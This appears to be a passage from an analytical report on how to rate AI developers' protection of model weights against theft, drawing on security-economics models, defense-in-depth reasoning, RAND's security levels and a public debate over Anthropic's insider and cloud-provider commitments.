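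The same parties can also fit different models, depending on what each one holds. If the developer and the provider each hold a usable copy of the weights, a thief needs to get past only the less careful of the two, so weakest link is the right model. If the provider holds only encrypted weights and the developer keeps the key elsewhere, a thief has to get past both, which is closer to best shot. Data in transit is exposed at both ends. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of a connection between two computers, where the less secure one determines how safe the communication is.

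### Insurance and the easiest target

Varian's parties can only protect the system or not. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags and colleagues give each of N parties a second option, self-insurance, which means reducing the damage from a successful attack, for example by keeping backups. The payoff of each party is:

Payoff = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

M is the party's initial wealth, p the probability of an attack and L the loss it would cause. The party chooses a protection level e and an insurance level s, each between 0 and 1, at unit costs b and c. H, the level of protection that results from everyone's choices, is the average of the e's under total effort, the minimum under weakest link and the maximum under best shot.

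Suppose ten parties each have an expected loss pL of 10, and each can buy protection for 2 or insurance for 4 (again invented numbers). Under total effort, one party's full protection raises average protection by only a tenth, which saves that party 1 and costs it 2. All ten therefore buy insurance and pay 4 each, although if they all protected themselves fully, each would pay 2 and lose nothing. Each would protect itself only if its expected loss were more than ten times the cost of protection and insurance were expensive enough.

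When the weakest link decides security, full protection by everyone is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. With these numbers, once the lowest protection level falls below 0.75, every party is better off insuring instead of protecting. If each party has an independent 1% chance of dropping its protection to zero, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten parties and 63% for a hundred. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, a slight rumor of one defection is enough to make everyone switch to insurance.

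They also conclude that best shot has no equilibrium in which anyone protects the system, because each party would rather leave it to somebody else. That is true only if all parties must act alike. If one of ten parties protects itself fully and the other nine do nothing, no party gains by changing what it does. The difficulty is agreeing on who pays, which a contract can settle.

Insurance is a weak option for model weights. A backup restores files that an attacker has deleted, but it does not prevent the harm a thief can do with a copy of the weights. A developer can limit its own commercial loss, for instance by releasing a better model soon after the theft, but this does little for people the thief harms with the old one. Without affordable insurance, the parties in the weakest-link game have no reason to choose it over protection, but they still face the coordination problem in Varian's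 version, because any common level of protection can persist as long as protection costs less than the expected loss.

The paper's main novelty is a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker attacks only whoever has the lowest protection, so each party wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. If the attacker always succeeds against the lowest, no stable set of fixed choices exists, because whoever is at the bottom would gain by moving just above the next one. The parties instead choose their protection at random within a range, and in nearly all settings they spend more on it than would be best for the group. The group would do better to leave one party as bait and protect the others minimally. But if full protection stops the attacker and costs no more than insurance, the only equilibrium in fixed choices is for everyone to protect fully.

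This game might describe competition between AI developers quite well. A thief who wants any leading model will go to the developer that is easiest to rob, so a developer's risk depends partly on its rivals' security. A thief who wants one particular company's weights doesn't fit the game. The group's best solution doesn't transfer either, because it assumes that only the victim suffers. If several developers have similarly dangerous models, outsiders face much the same harm whichever one loses its weights. For them the whole industry is a weakest-link system, which may be part of why Google DeepMind made its SL4 recommendation conditional on the rest of the field adopting it. (A decoy would still be useful. Grossklags and colleagues suggest a "honeypot", a computer set up to attract attackers, and a file of worthless weights could serve as one.)

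Grossklags and colleagues warn that requiring full protection from every individual wastes resources where a single strong defense would protect everyone, and that employees may come to ignore such a policy. Their warning counts against a strict weakest-link standard where controls back each other up.

### Should a defender wait for the attack?

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009) drops the earlier models' assumption that the parties know what an attack costs and what it does. It also has only one defender, so there is no free riding. The defender faces several possible threats and is unsure how much each would cost the attacker. The attacker repeatedly attacks the weakest link, and the defender can add protection after seeing where the attack came. Böhme and Moore show that the defender may rationally leave gaps open at first, even when good defenses are available.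 How much the defender should spend early and how much later depends on what the defender knows about coming attacks and how much later upgrades cost.

For example, suppose a system has ten routes in, and each costs 1 to close. Only one is cheap enough for the attacker to use, and the defender doesn't know which. Closing all ten in advance costs 10. Waiting costs the damage from one successful attack, plus 1 to close the route it revealed, so waiting is cheaper if the attack does less than 9 in damage. A defender who knew the route would close it in advance for 1, so the reason to wait is the uncertainty.

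Waiting can make sense for payment-card fraud, one of the cases Böhme and Moore discuss, because each fraud is small and the bank learns from it. With weight theft, the first success gives the thief the whole model for good. The damage from one attack might therefore be 1,000 in the units of the example, in which case closing all ten routes is clearly right. The defender also may not learn anything from the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

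But a developer can learn where its defenses are weak without losing its weights, from hired testers, from intrusions that don't reach the weights and from attacks on other companies. The Mythos Preview incident at Anthropic, for example, exposed a weakness in contractor access with no known loss of weights. Developers also train new models regularly, so what they learn from a theft can protect the next model, though not the stolen one.

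The argument for waiting therefore applies better to some gaps than to others. A developer could reasonably postpone a control if an attacker who used the gap would still need several more steps that are likely to be detected before reaching the weights, but it could not justify waiting for a theft before securing an unprotected copy on the network. An assessor who counts each gap as one unmet control treats both fixes as equally good candidates for delay.

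### When the attacker also chooses

Varian ends his paper with a model in which the attacker's effort cancels out the defender's. If the attacker's ratio of costs to prize is high compared with the defender's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) describes a contest in which both sides simultaneously divide their forces among many targets. The larger force wins each target, and the defender wins ties.

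The targets form networks of two types. A weakest-link network falls if the attacker wins any one of its targets, and a best-shot network falls only if he wins all of them. The attacker needs to bring down one network, while the defender has to hold them all. Kovenock and Roberson summarize the balance of strength in one number:

α = v_D ÷ (v_A × exposure)

Here v_D is the value of a successful defense to the defender, and v_A is the value of a successful attack to the attacker. A weakest-link network of n targets adds n to the exposure, while a best-shot network of the same size adds only 1/n. If α is at least 1, the attacker doesn't attack with probability 1 − 1/α. If α is below 1, the attacker always attacks, and the defender leaves everything undefended with probability 1 − α because a full defense isn't worth the cost.

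The type of network can matter more than the amount at stake. Suppose the defender values the weights three times as much as the thief does, and there are five targets. The chances of theft and average spending in this table follow from the equilibrium strategies that Kovenock and Roberson derive:

| | The thief needs any one target | The thief needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 5 | 0.2 |
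| α | 0.6 | 15 |
| Chance that the thief stays away | 0% | 93% |
| Chance of theft | 70% | 3% |
| Defender's average spending (thief's prize = 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The defender on the left spends nine times as much and still usually loses. Adding a sixth target hurts this defender because it gives the attacker another way in, but it helps the defender on the right, where the attacker must overcome it too.

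The formula also handles mixtures, which are probably closer to the situation at a real AI company. Suppose a thief must beat four separate defenses to reach the main copy of the weights, but only one to reach a forgotten copy. The exposure is ¼ + 1 = 1.25, and with the same stakes as before, the chance of theft is about 21%. Adding a fifth defense around the main copy lowers this to 20%, while deleting the forgotten copy lowers it to about 4%. A score that counts met controls might rise by one point for either improvement.

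In every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one network, and within a weakest-link network he strikes only one target, picked at random. A record of past attacks would therefore be a poor guide to which targets need protection. This result depends on the larger force always winning. Kovenock and Roberson contrast it with a model by Clark and Konrad, in which luck plays a larger part and the attacker goes after every target. They also cite an experiment they ran with Sheremeta in 2010, in which attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time when the larger force always won. When luck played a larger part, attackers did so almost 45% of the time and attacked all the targets less than 30% of the time, although in theory they should always attack all of them.

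Two assumptions only partly fit the protection of model weights. The first is that both sides move at once, so the attacker can't see how the defender has divided its resources. This is reasonable for unannounced searches for stray copies or random checks on staff, but a patient state attacker can study a company's buildings, suppliers and software for months before acting. Publishing exactly which control is missing also weakens this assumption, because thieves can read the assessment as well as customers. The second assumption is that the attacker must defeat each obstacle in a best-shot network separately. If one stolen administrator password gets the attacker past all five obstacles, the column on the right no longer applies.

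### Which score fits which case?

In all these models, F, H or the type of network describes how separate efforts become security, and the rest describes what the parties want. An assessor who rates a finished system needs only the first part. The same pair of efforts can be excellent or useless depending on how they combine. With the function P from Varian's example, an uneven pair and an even pair give these reliabilities:

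| Efforts | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 and 0 | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 1.39 and 1.39 | 94% | 75% | 75% |

Scoring by the minimum ranks the even pair first in every column, which is wrong under best shot. Scoring by the sum also ranks the even pair first, but it gives the uneven pair nearly as high a score, including under weakest link, where that pair's protection is worthless. A score can rank systems correctly only if it combines their parts the same way the systems do.

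Hirshleifer also describes intermediate rules, which rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give the smallest the greatest weight. They fall between total effort, where all the weights are equal, and weakest link, where only the smallest contribution counts. A score built this way could suit a company where the worst area matters most but the others still count. However, someone would have to estimate the weights, and the models don't include a method for doing so.

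None of this justifies the strict level. Varian's xᵢ are amounts of effort, all measured on one scale, but a list of controls mixes screen locks with hardware enclaves and marks each as met or unmet, so "the smallest effort" has no clear meaning across it. The models support taking the minimum over things a thief can choose between, such as copies of the weights, companies that hold them or complete routes to them. Controls along a single route need a different rule, which depends on whether the thief must beat all of them or only one.

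## When does defense in depth make a single gap harmless?

A missing control does little harm if the thief still has to beat other working defenses on the same attack path. For this reason the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, in his essay *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. He argues that good security systems are over-engineered, like planes and bridges, rather than built as chains. A plane can still land after losing an engine, and a bridge doesn't fall when one screw breaks.

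Hoepman's main example is a house with locks on every door and a burglar alarm. A burglar who breaks a lock still has to get past the alarm, so Hoepman defines the security of the house as the strength of the weakest lock combined with that of the alarm. The weakest lock matters because the burglar can choose his door, and the alarm adds protection because it covers all the doors.

Redundancy doesn't always help, though. Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them from. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the same problem with the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers rely on to find websites. An attacker who wants to shut the service down has to disable all 13. But if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, the extra servers only give the attacker more places to attack.

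Hoepman also counts logging as a second line of defense. The operator of an electronic purse can spot a cloned card in the transaction records and block it, which keeps the losses small. With weights, reading the log after the theft is too late, so logging only works as a defense if copying the weights takes longer than noticing the copying. RAND gives the example of a server that limits output to 400 kilobytes an hour. One terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to copy at that rate, or almost 30 years if the thief needed only a tenth of the data. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, the full terabyte would take about 13 minutes. Checking the logs weekly is therefore a serious obstacle to theft when output is limited this tightly, but nearly useless when it is unrestricted.

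### Layers on one path and separate paths

Hoepman and the people he criticizes are each right about part of the system. Layers on the same attack path back each other up, but a strong defense on one path does not protect another.

Suppose a thief can attack the main servers, which have three independent layers of protection, or a backup, which has one. Each layer fails 10% of the time. The thief gets through the servers' layers 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and through the backup's layer 10% of the time. If he tries both and the attempts are independent, he succeeds 10.1% of the time. The table shows how this changes when the developer adds, loses or moves one layer.

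| Change | Server path | Backup path | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| Remove one of the three server layers | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Remove the only backup layer | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a fourth server layer | 0.01% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Add a second backup layer | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Move one layer from the servers to the backup | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

Losing a server layer makes theft through the server ten times as likely but hardly changes the overall chance of theft, because the thief would mostly get in through the backup anyway. Losing the backup layer gives him the weights. An equally weighted sum of controls deducts the same amount for either loss, and either loss means the strict level is not met.

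Moving a layer from the servers to the backup leaves the number of layers at four but cuts the chance of theft to a fifth. Engineers who protect physical sites call the result balance. Wyss's *Quantifying the Degree of Balance in Physical Protection Systems* defines a balanced system as one in which every path an adversary might take is about equally difficult. RAND applies the same idea to data centers at SL3, requiring at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines. A building with five checkpoints at the front and one at the loading dock would fail this test, although it averages three per entrance.

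The right calculation here is therefore to multiply the failure rates along each path and then find the weakest path. That path alone gives 10%, very close to the true 10.1%. But when many paths are about equally weak, as with the ten equally careful suppliers described earlier, an assessor who looked only at the weakest path would greatly underestimate the risk.

Some layers protect several paths at once, as the burglar alarm does. If the developer encrypts both the main copy and the backup, and the thief fails to get the key 90% of the time, his chance of success falls from 10.1% to 1.0%. Removing the backup's own layer would raise his chance to 10%, compared with 100% without encryption. But few defenses cover every path. Encrypting stored files doesn't stop someone from reconstructing a model from its answers. This is why RAND says that protection against one category of attack doesn't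 make up for gaps in another. It claims only that separate categories "often" act as independent paths, however.

Lacking the screen lock from the SL1 list is more like losing one of the three server layers than losing the only backup layer, at least if the developer has the right controls behind it. At SL2, RAND calls for keeping the weights off laptops and having employees confirm sensitive actions with a physical security key, either every time or whenever about a minute has passed since the last confirmation. Someone who sits down at an unlocked laptop would then usually need the key as well. At a company where researchers keep weights on unencrypted laptops, a screen lock could be the only control stopping a visitor from getting the weights.

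Nobody can measure whether a layer fails 10% of the time against a determined state, and some security specialists doubt that probabilities apply at all to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that probability describes the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker will do, even if the attacker already knows. They concede that estimates for one-off attacks by hostile governments can't rest on statistics. Probabilities are still useful for comparisons that hold over a wide range of values. In the example, removing the only backup layer is worse than removing one of the three server layers whenever the layers fail less than 100% of the time, so an assessor can rank the two gaps without knowing the true rate.

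### When several layers fail together

The figure of 0.1% for the server path depends heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that defeats all three at once, known as a common-cause failure. The chance of getting through becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021, or about 2.1%

That is 21 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth layer that the same event would also defeat lowers the total only from 2.10% to 2.01%, while halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to 1.1%. A developer in this position would gain more from finding out what the existing layers have in common than from adding another.

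*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. The plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, but one tsunami disabled several of them at once. The owner could have prevented this by waterproofing some of the equipment or moving it uphill. Nuclear engineers therefore want layers of defense to be independent and different in design, as well as numerous.

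At an AI company, the equivalent of the tsunami could be a stolen administrator account. If the door badges, the code review tool and the weight server all rely on the same login system, someone who controls that system gets past all three. RAND's SL1 list recommends single sign-on, meaning one login for many systems, because each extra way to log in is another thing to attack. This is sensible, but it means the layers that depend on that login are not independent. Carelessness can also defeat several layers at once, as when an employee walks away from an unlocked laptop with the security key still plugged in.

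Two defenses can fail together even without a single shared event, because the same attacks are hard for both to stop. Littlewood and Strigini draw on research into software that several teams write separately, so that one team's mistake won't appear in every version. If two versions each failed once in a thousand uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. In experiments the failures were strongly correlated, probably because some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody. The combined systems were therefore much less reliable than independence would predict, though still a lot more reliable on average than single versions.

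For two security layers A and B, Littlewood and Strigini give the formula:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the layers' average failure rates over all the attacks they face. The covariance is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their failures are unrelated, and negative if each layer tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

Suppose attacks come in two equally common types. Layers A and B each miss 1% of type 1 and 19% of type 2, while layer C misses 19% of type 1 and 1% of type 2. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, and the layers fail independently within each type.

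| Pair of layers | Both miss a type 1 attack | Both miss a type 2 attack | Both miss an average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| A and C | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Treating the layers as fully independent would give 1% for either pair, which is too low for A and B and too high for A and C. An assessor who scored each layer alone would give all three the same mark and couldn't tell that A and C make a far better pair. The difference grows if the thief knows about the weakness, because he will then use only type 2 attacks and get past A and B 19 times as often as past A and C.

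Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to reduce this overlap. "Separation" keeps layers apart, for example on different machines with different administrators, and designers can expect independence from it at best. In "forced diversity", designers deliberately use different methods or software, so that the same flaw is less likely to appear in every layer. In "tailored diversity", they find out which attacks get past the existing layers and add a layer that is strong against those attacks, as layer C is. Tailored diversity can do better than independence, but developers need failure rates for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini found in 2004 that tests of intrusion detection systems often reported only averages.

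With such rates, an assessor can also calculate an upper limit on how often layers fail together, without assuming that they fail independently. Two layers can't both miss a type of attack more often than the better one misses it. A and C therefore fail together at most 1% of the time, while for A and B the limit is 10%, no better than one layer alone.

### RAND's two, four and eight layers

RAND requires two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers are independent if the security team believes each would hold even if an attacker had completely defeated all the others. This definition excludes many useful controls. For example, the logs on the slow server described above would be nearly worthless without the limit on data leaving it, so the two together count as at most one layer.

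The main reason for requiring several layers is the zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND says an SL3 team has to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, because they are insiders, have a zero-day, or have spent more time studying the system than its builders have. At SL4 and SL5, attackers are likely to have many zero-days or to find new ones quickly. RAND notes that defending against someone with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against someone with two, and that software monitoring and modest defense in depth may not stop the attacker with 50.

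A rough model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each zero-day has a 2% chance of working against any given layer, independently of the rest. A thief with two zero-days then has about a 4% chance of beating a given layer, and a thief with 50 has about a 64% chance. Their chances of beating every layer are:

| Independent layers | Thief with 2 zero-days | Thief with 50 zero-days |
|---|---|---|
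| 2 (SL3) | 0.16% | 40% |
| 4 (SL4) | less than 0.001% | 16% |
| 8 (SL5) | practically zero | 2.7% |

Two layers are plenty against the weaker thief but not against the stronger one. The numbers two, four and eight look like a rule of thumb, but the model doesn't prove them right, since a different success rate would require a different number of layers. The model also assumes that the layers share no software. If every layer ran on the same operating system and the zero-days were flaws in that system, the stronger thief would get through 64% of the time however many layers there were. This may be part of why RAND wants critical protections built into hardware from SL4 upward.

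RAND also says reviewers should test each layer on its own and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. To test an inner layer, they start behind the outer ones. At SL3, hired attackers get the system's design and code along with an employee's login. At SL4, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out, while software inside the protected area keeps trying to contact the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections happened about 300 times a year on classified government networks that run such automatic tests, even though those networks were supposed to have no internet connection.

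Testing layers one at a time can show that each works without the others, but it can't show that they have different weaknesses. Tested separately, layers A, B and C in the earlier example would all get the same result. Littlewood and Strigini point out that evaluating two defenses separately is not enough to evaluate the pair. Reviewers could try any attack that beats one layer on all the others and record the results by type of attack. They would also need to look for shared logins, software, suppliers and staff, which an attack on a single layer might never reveal.

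### Does one failed layer mean the system has failed?

The reason to demand eight layers is that some might break, so it seems odd to declare failure when one does. But if one layer stops working while the others still stop attacks, there is no visible sign of the failure, and the developer may lose the next layer in the same way.

For example, suppose each of four layers has a 10% chance per year of breaking without anyone noticing. If nobody tests them, the chance that all four are broken after five years is 2.8%. If the developer tests every layer each year and repairs any that have failed, the chance at the end of any year is 0.01%. The four layers therefore give much less protection without a rule that requires someone to act when the first one breaks.

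A nuclear accident in 1961 shows how much of the safety margin can disappear before any harm occurs. Ee and colleagues describe how an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the plane made two others ineffective, and only the last one prevented an explosion. The safety system worked, but a single accident had defeated three of its mechanisms, and nobody would have wanted to rely on the fourth alone again.

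The strict rule also reflects how little the defender knows. Reviewers can estimate how well the remaining layers would stop known attacks. But the extra layers are there for attacks nobody has thought of, and reviewers can't measure how much protection against those is lost when a layer breaks. The failure also casts doubt on the other layers, because the team can't rule out a shared flaw until it knows why this one failed.

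The obvious reply is that the rule overstates the danger on the day of the test. When one of the three server layers in the earlier example fails, the chance of getting through that path rises to 1%, which is still a tenth of the risk on the backup path. A customer who read only that the system's "security had failed" might think that the weights were exposed. The rule is also harder on systems with more layers. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing its test, the results are:

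| Layers | Chance that at least one fails its test | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.000001% |

The system with eight layers is the most likely to fail the review, even though it is by far the least likely to have no protection at all. A developer could respond by declaring fewer layers. If it has five and SL4 requires four, it is more likely to pass if it declares four and leaves the fifth out of the review, even though testing the fifth would improve security. An assessor could remove this incentive by counting the layers that pass and comparing that number with the requirement.

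A failed layer matters more when fewer layers remain. In the zero-day model, going from four layers to three raises the stronger thief's chance of success from 16% to 26%, while going from two to one raises it from 40% to 64%. Losing the last layer on a path raises it to 100%. The result under RAND's testing rule is the same in all three cases. That is reasonable as an instruction to repair the layer, which the developer should always do, but it is too crude as a rating. RAND defines the levels by which attackers a system would likely stop, and a system that has lost one of four layers might still stop most of them.

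An assessor can keep the strict test and still report the danger accurately by counting the working independent layers on the path that has the fewest. The example developer, with three layers on the servers and one on the backup, would score one. Its score would stay at one if it lost a server layer but fall to zero if it lost the backup layer. This count treats strong and weak layers alike, so a locked cabinet counts as much as an armed guard, and it depends on the assessor having an accurate map of the paths. RAND's lists group controls under headings such as physical security and personnel security, but they don't show which controls stand between a thief and a particular copy of the weights.

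## How should a developer that meets advanced controls but misses basic ones be rated?

When a basic control is missing, an assessor has to find out whether the developer's advanced controls apply to the attack path that the gap opens. It also helps to know why the control is missing. Developer B from the earlier example, which has 15 SL4 controls but no record of the copies of its weights, might be careless or partway through a sensible plan.

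### The same data limit beside two different gaps

Suppose a developer has hardware that limits how fast data can leave its weight servers (an SL4 control) but doesn't track copies of the weights (an SL2 control). The limit is a powerful defense. Thiergart and colleagues include a physical version in their draft standard for SL5, intended to prevent theft of the weights even if other defenses fail. But it protects only the copies on those servers, and the developer may have others it doesn't know about.

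Say the thief has a 1% chance of getting the weights out past the limit, and a 50% chance of stealing a copy stored anywhere else, if one exists. With these invented figures, his overall chance of success is:

| Chance that a stray copy exists | Theft with this limit | Theft with a limit ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 50% | 26% | 25% |

If a developer doesn't track copies of the weights, neither it nor the assessor can tell which row it is in. The missing control should therefore lower the rating, unless the developer can show in some other way that no copy is outside the limit.

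The limit can provide part of that proof. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the rate in RAND's example, a terabyte of weights can't have left over the network during the model's lifetime. If the developer trained a model entirely behind the limit, every untracked copy is behind it too, unless someone carried one out on a drive. A model trained before the limit was in place could have copies anywhere. The same unmet control is therefore a small problem for the newer model but a serious one for the older model, so the assessor may have to rate them separately.

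In the draft SL5 design, each isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights sits in a single building, and any transfer that exceeds the size limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives. A developer with a very strict limit may therefore move more drives than before, and it needs to keep track of them.

Now suppose the developer tracks every copy but takes two months to install security updates on office laptops, which hold no weights. A thief who takes over a laptop still has to reach the servers and get the weights past the limit. If slow updating raises his chance of taking over a useful laptop from 10% to 50%, and the limit stops him 99% of the time, his chance of stealing the weights rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The risk is five times higher but still small, so a rating at the bottom of the scale would badly understate this developer's protection.

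The limit works only if nobody can switch it off from a laptop. If one hijacked laptop in ten belongs to an administrator who can switch it off, the chance of theft is about 5.5% with slow updates and 1.1% with prompt ones. A limit built into hardware should be much harder to switch off remotely than one set in the network, where Anthropic enforced its limits in February 2026. An assessor should ask who can change the limit, and from which machines.

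Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the company's own security standard, called the first version of these limits preliminary. The company expected to tighten them until even an attacker with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. It also reported that building the limits required staff to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Work on an advanced control can evidently fix some basic weaknesses too.

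### Controls that take years to build

RAND advises developers to complete one level before investing in the next. This fits how it built the lists, since a missing SL2 control usually exposes the developer to professional hackers and everyone more capable, and a missing SL4 control usually only to leading states.

RAND makes an exception for organizations that must reach several levels within a few years. Suppose SL3 takes a developer one year, SL4 takes two more, and a secure building for SL5 takes three. If the developer works in order, it finishes the building after six years. If it starts construction immediately, it could finish everything in three, but it would spend the first year funding SL5 while still missing parts of SL3.

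The SL5 Task Force made this exception the basis of its standard. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues deals with facilities, hardware and organizational capabilities first, because a developer can't add them at short notice. Buildings must follow US government rules for rooms holding classified information. Developers have to approach chip makers while the chips are still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop. Staff vetting has five tiers. The top two require verified interviews with the employee and with references, and only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. The draft aims to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

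The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also requires many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards, but leave the details to later revisions. A developer that met every requirement in the draft and did nothing else would therefore have a very uneven set of controls.

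To identify this cause, an assessor can look for contracts, a budget, a construction schedule and a date by which the developer will meet the missing lower controls. But a long lead time only explains why a developer has started on an advanced control, not why it lacks a basic one that takes a few weeks, since it could do both at once. A shortage of security staff might explain the missing basic control. Anthropic had expected that 5% to 10% of its employees would need to work on security, and reported in May 2025 that 5.2% did, counting related roles. With staffing near the bottom of that range, a large long-term project could well take people away from routine work.

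Even if the developer has a good explanation, a missing control should count fully against the rating, because an unfinished control doesn't stop a thief. Research also shouldn't raise a rating until it protects something, even if it may turn out to be very valuable. For example, Anthropic's policy promises "moonshot" security projects aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company selected two and began work on them by April 2026.

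### A different measure that does the same job

A developer might lack a control because it uses a different one to reach the same goal. The planned controls that Anthropic described in October 2024 included automatic updates for all devices and a rule that any device missing critical updates loses access until it installs them. A developer that enforced such a rule could be slow to update its laptops and still keep the out-of-date ones away from the weights.

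Anthropic's later report describes another obstacle for someone who has hijacked an employee's laptop. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls make theft harder but don't fully replace installing updates promptly, because a thief could keep control of the laptop until the owner's request was approved.

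The developer should have to name the goal of the missing control and show that the alternative achieves it against the same attackers. For the laptops, the assessor could try to reach the weight servers from one that is two months out of date. The assessor also needs a list of exemptions, because a thief will look for any executives or research machines that the rule doesn't cover. Even Anthropic, which has added more than 100 controls, listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks in May 2025.

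If the alternative passes, the assessor should mark the control as fully met. The hardware limit, however strong, would not pass as an alternative to copy tracking because it doesn't find copies, so crediting it would let one control compensate for the lack of another.

Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals instead of its lists of controls, at least in the wording current in 2025, so it can use an alternative to any listed control. To show that the company falls short of SL2, an outsider would have to show that a professional hacker could still reach the weights, not just that an SL2 control is missing. This avoids penalizing a company for a better solution, but an assessor should put the burden of proof on the developer, since only the developer knows what it does instead.

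### Attackers left out of the promise

A control may also be missing because the developer never promised to stop the attackers it is meant for. For example, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is on a different scale from RAND's SL3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

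The attackers covered by the standard include criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and states that attack many targets at once with known techniques. The standard excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these groups much more dangerous.

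It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. "Basic" insiders, who have no such access, are in scope. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes. Anthropic activated the standard that same month and called the change to the policy minor.

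The company has controls against these insiders, such as the second person's approval, but doesn't promise that they are sufficient. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers that a system should likely stop. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still not meet SL3.

An exclusion can also weaken protection against attackers who remain in scope. A commenter in the debate described below pointed out that criminals typically hack an employee and use that person's access. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, and the company can't stop them from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal using one of their accounts either. An assessor should ask how many people the exclusion covers and test whether an outsider with one of their accounts could steal the weights.

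### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models in data centers that belong to other companies, which led to a public dispute about what it had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the data centers that hold them. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.) Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and copies of its weights sit in many data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved it, an espionage team could alter the access logs and get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thinks a competent team could then extract the weights without much trouble. He cites an Anthropic paper on how to make such extraction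 much harder, and notes that most of its measures are not yet standard practice in data centers.

Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised, but he didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and has made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. The 2025 report partly supports his reply, since it says partners must have equivalent controls, including logical separation, insider threat protections and penetration tests. But Habryka says Clinton also wrote to him that the May 2025 change on insiders addressed his concerns, which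 suggests Anthropic had excluded this attack from its promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said he reads "insider" as covering people at partner companies who have authorized access. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the broader reading would cover perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights. He then conceded that the policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which more people have, and said he wasn't sure why it does.

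The concession matters because it puts many cloud employees back in scope. If a sophisticated insider is someone with authorized access to the weights, then a data center manager without that authorization is an ordinary attacker whom Anthropic promised to stop. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for the manager to steal anything, but he wasn't confident.

Another participant argued that Amazon's staff couldn't extract the weights. Amazon's Nitro system gives no employee, however senior, access to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He has a point, because a review that finds no way to log in doesn't show that the machine would withstand someone opening it up. The Nitro review is also little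 evidence about Google's or Microsoft's systems. But nobody in the debate showed that physical access is enough to extract weights from the machines that run Anthropic's models.

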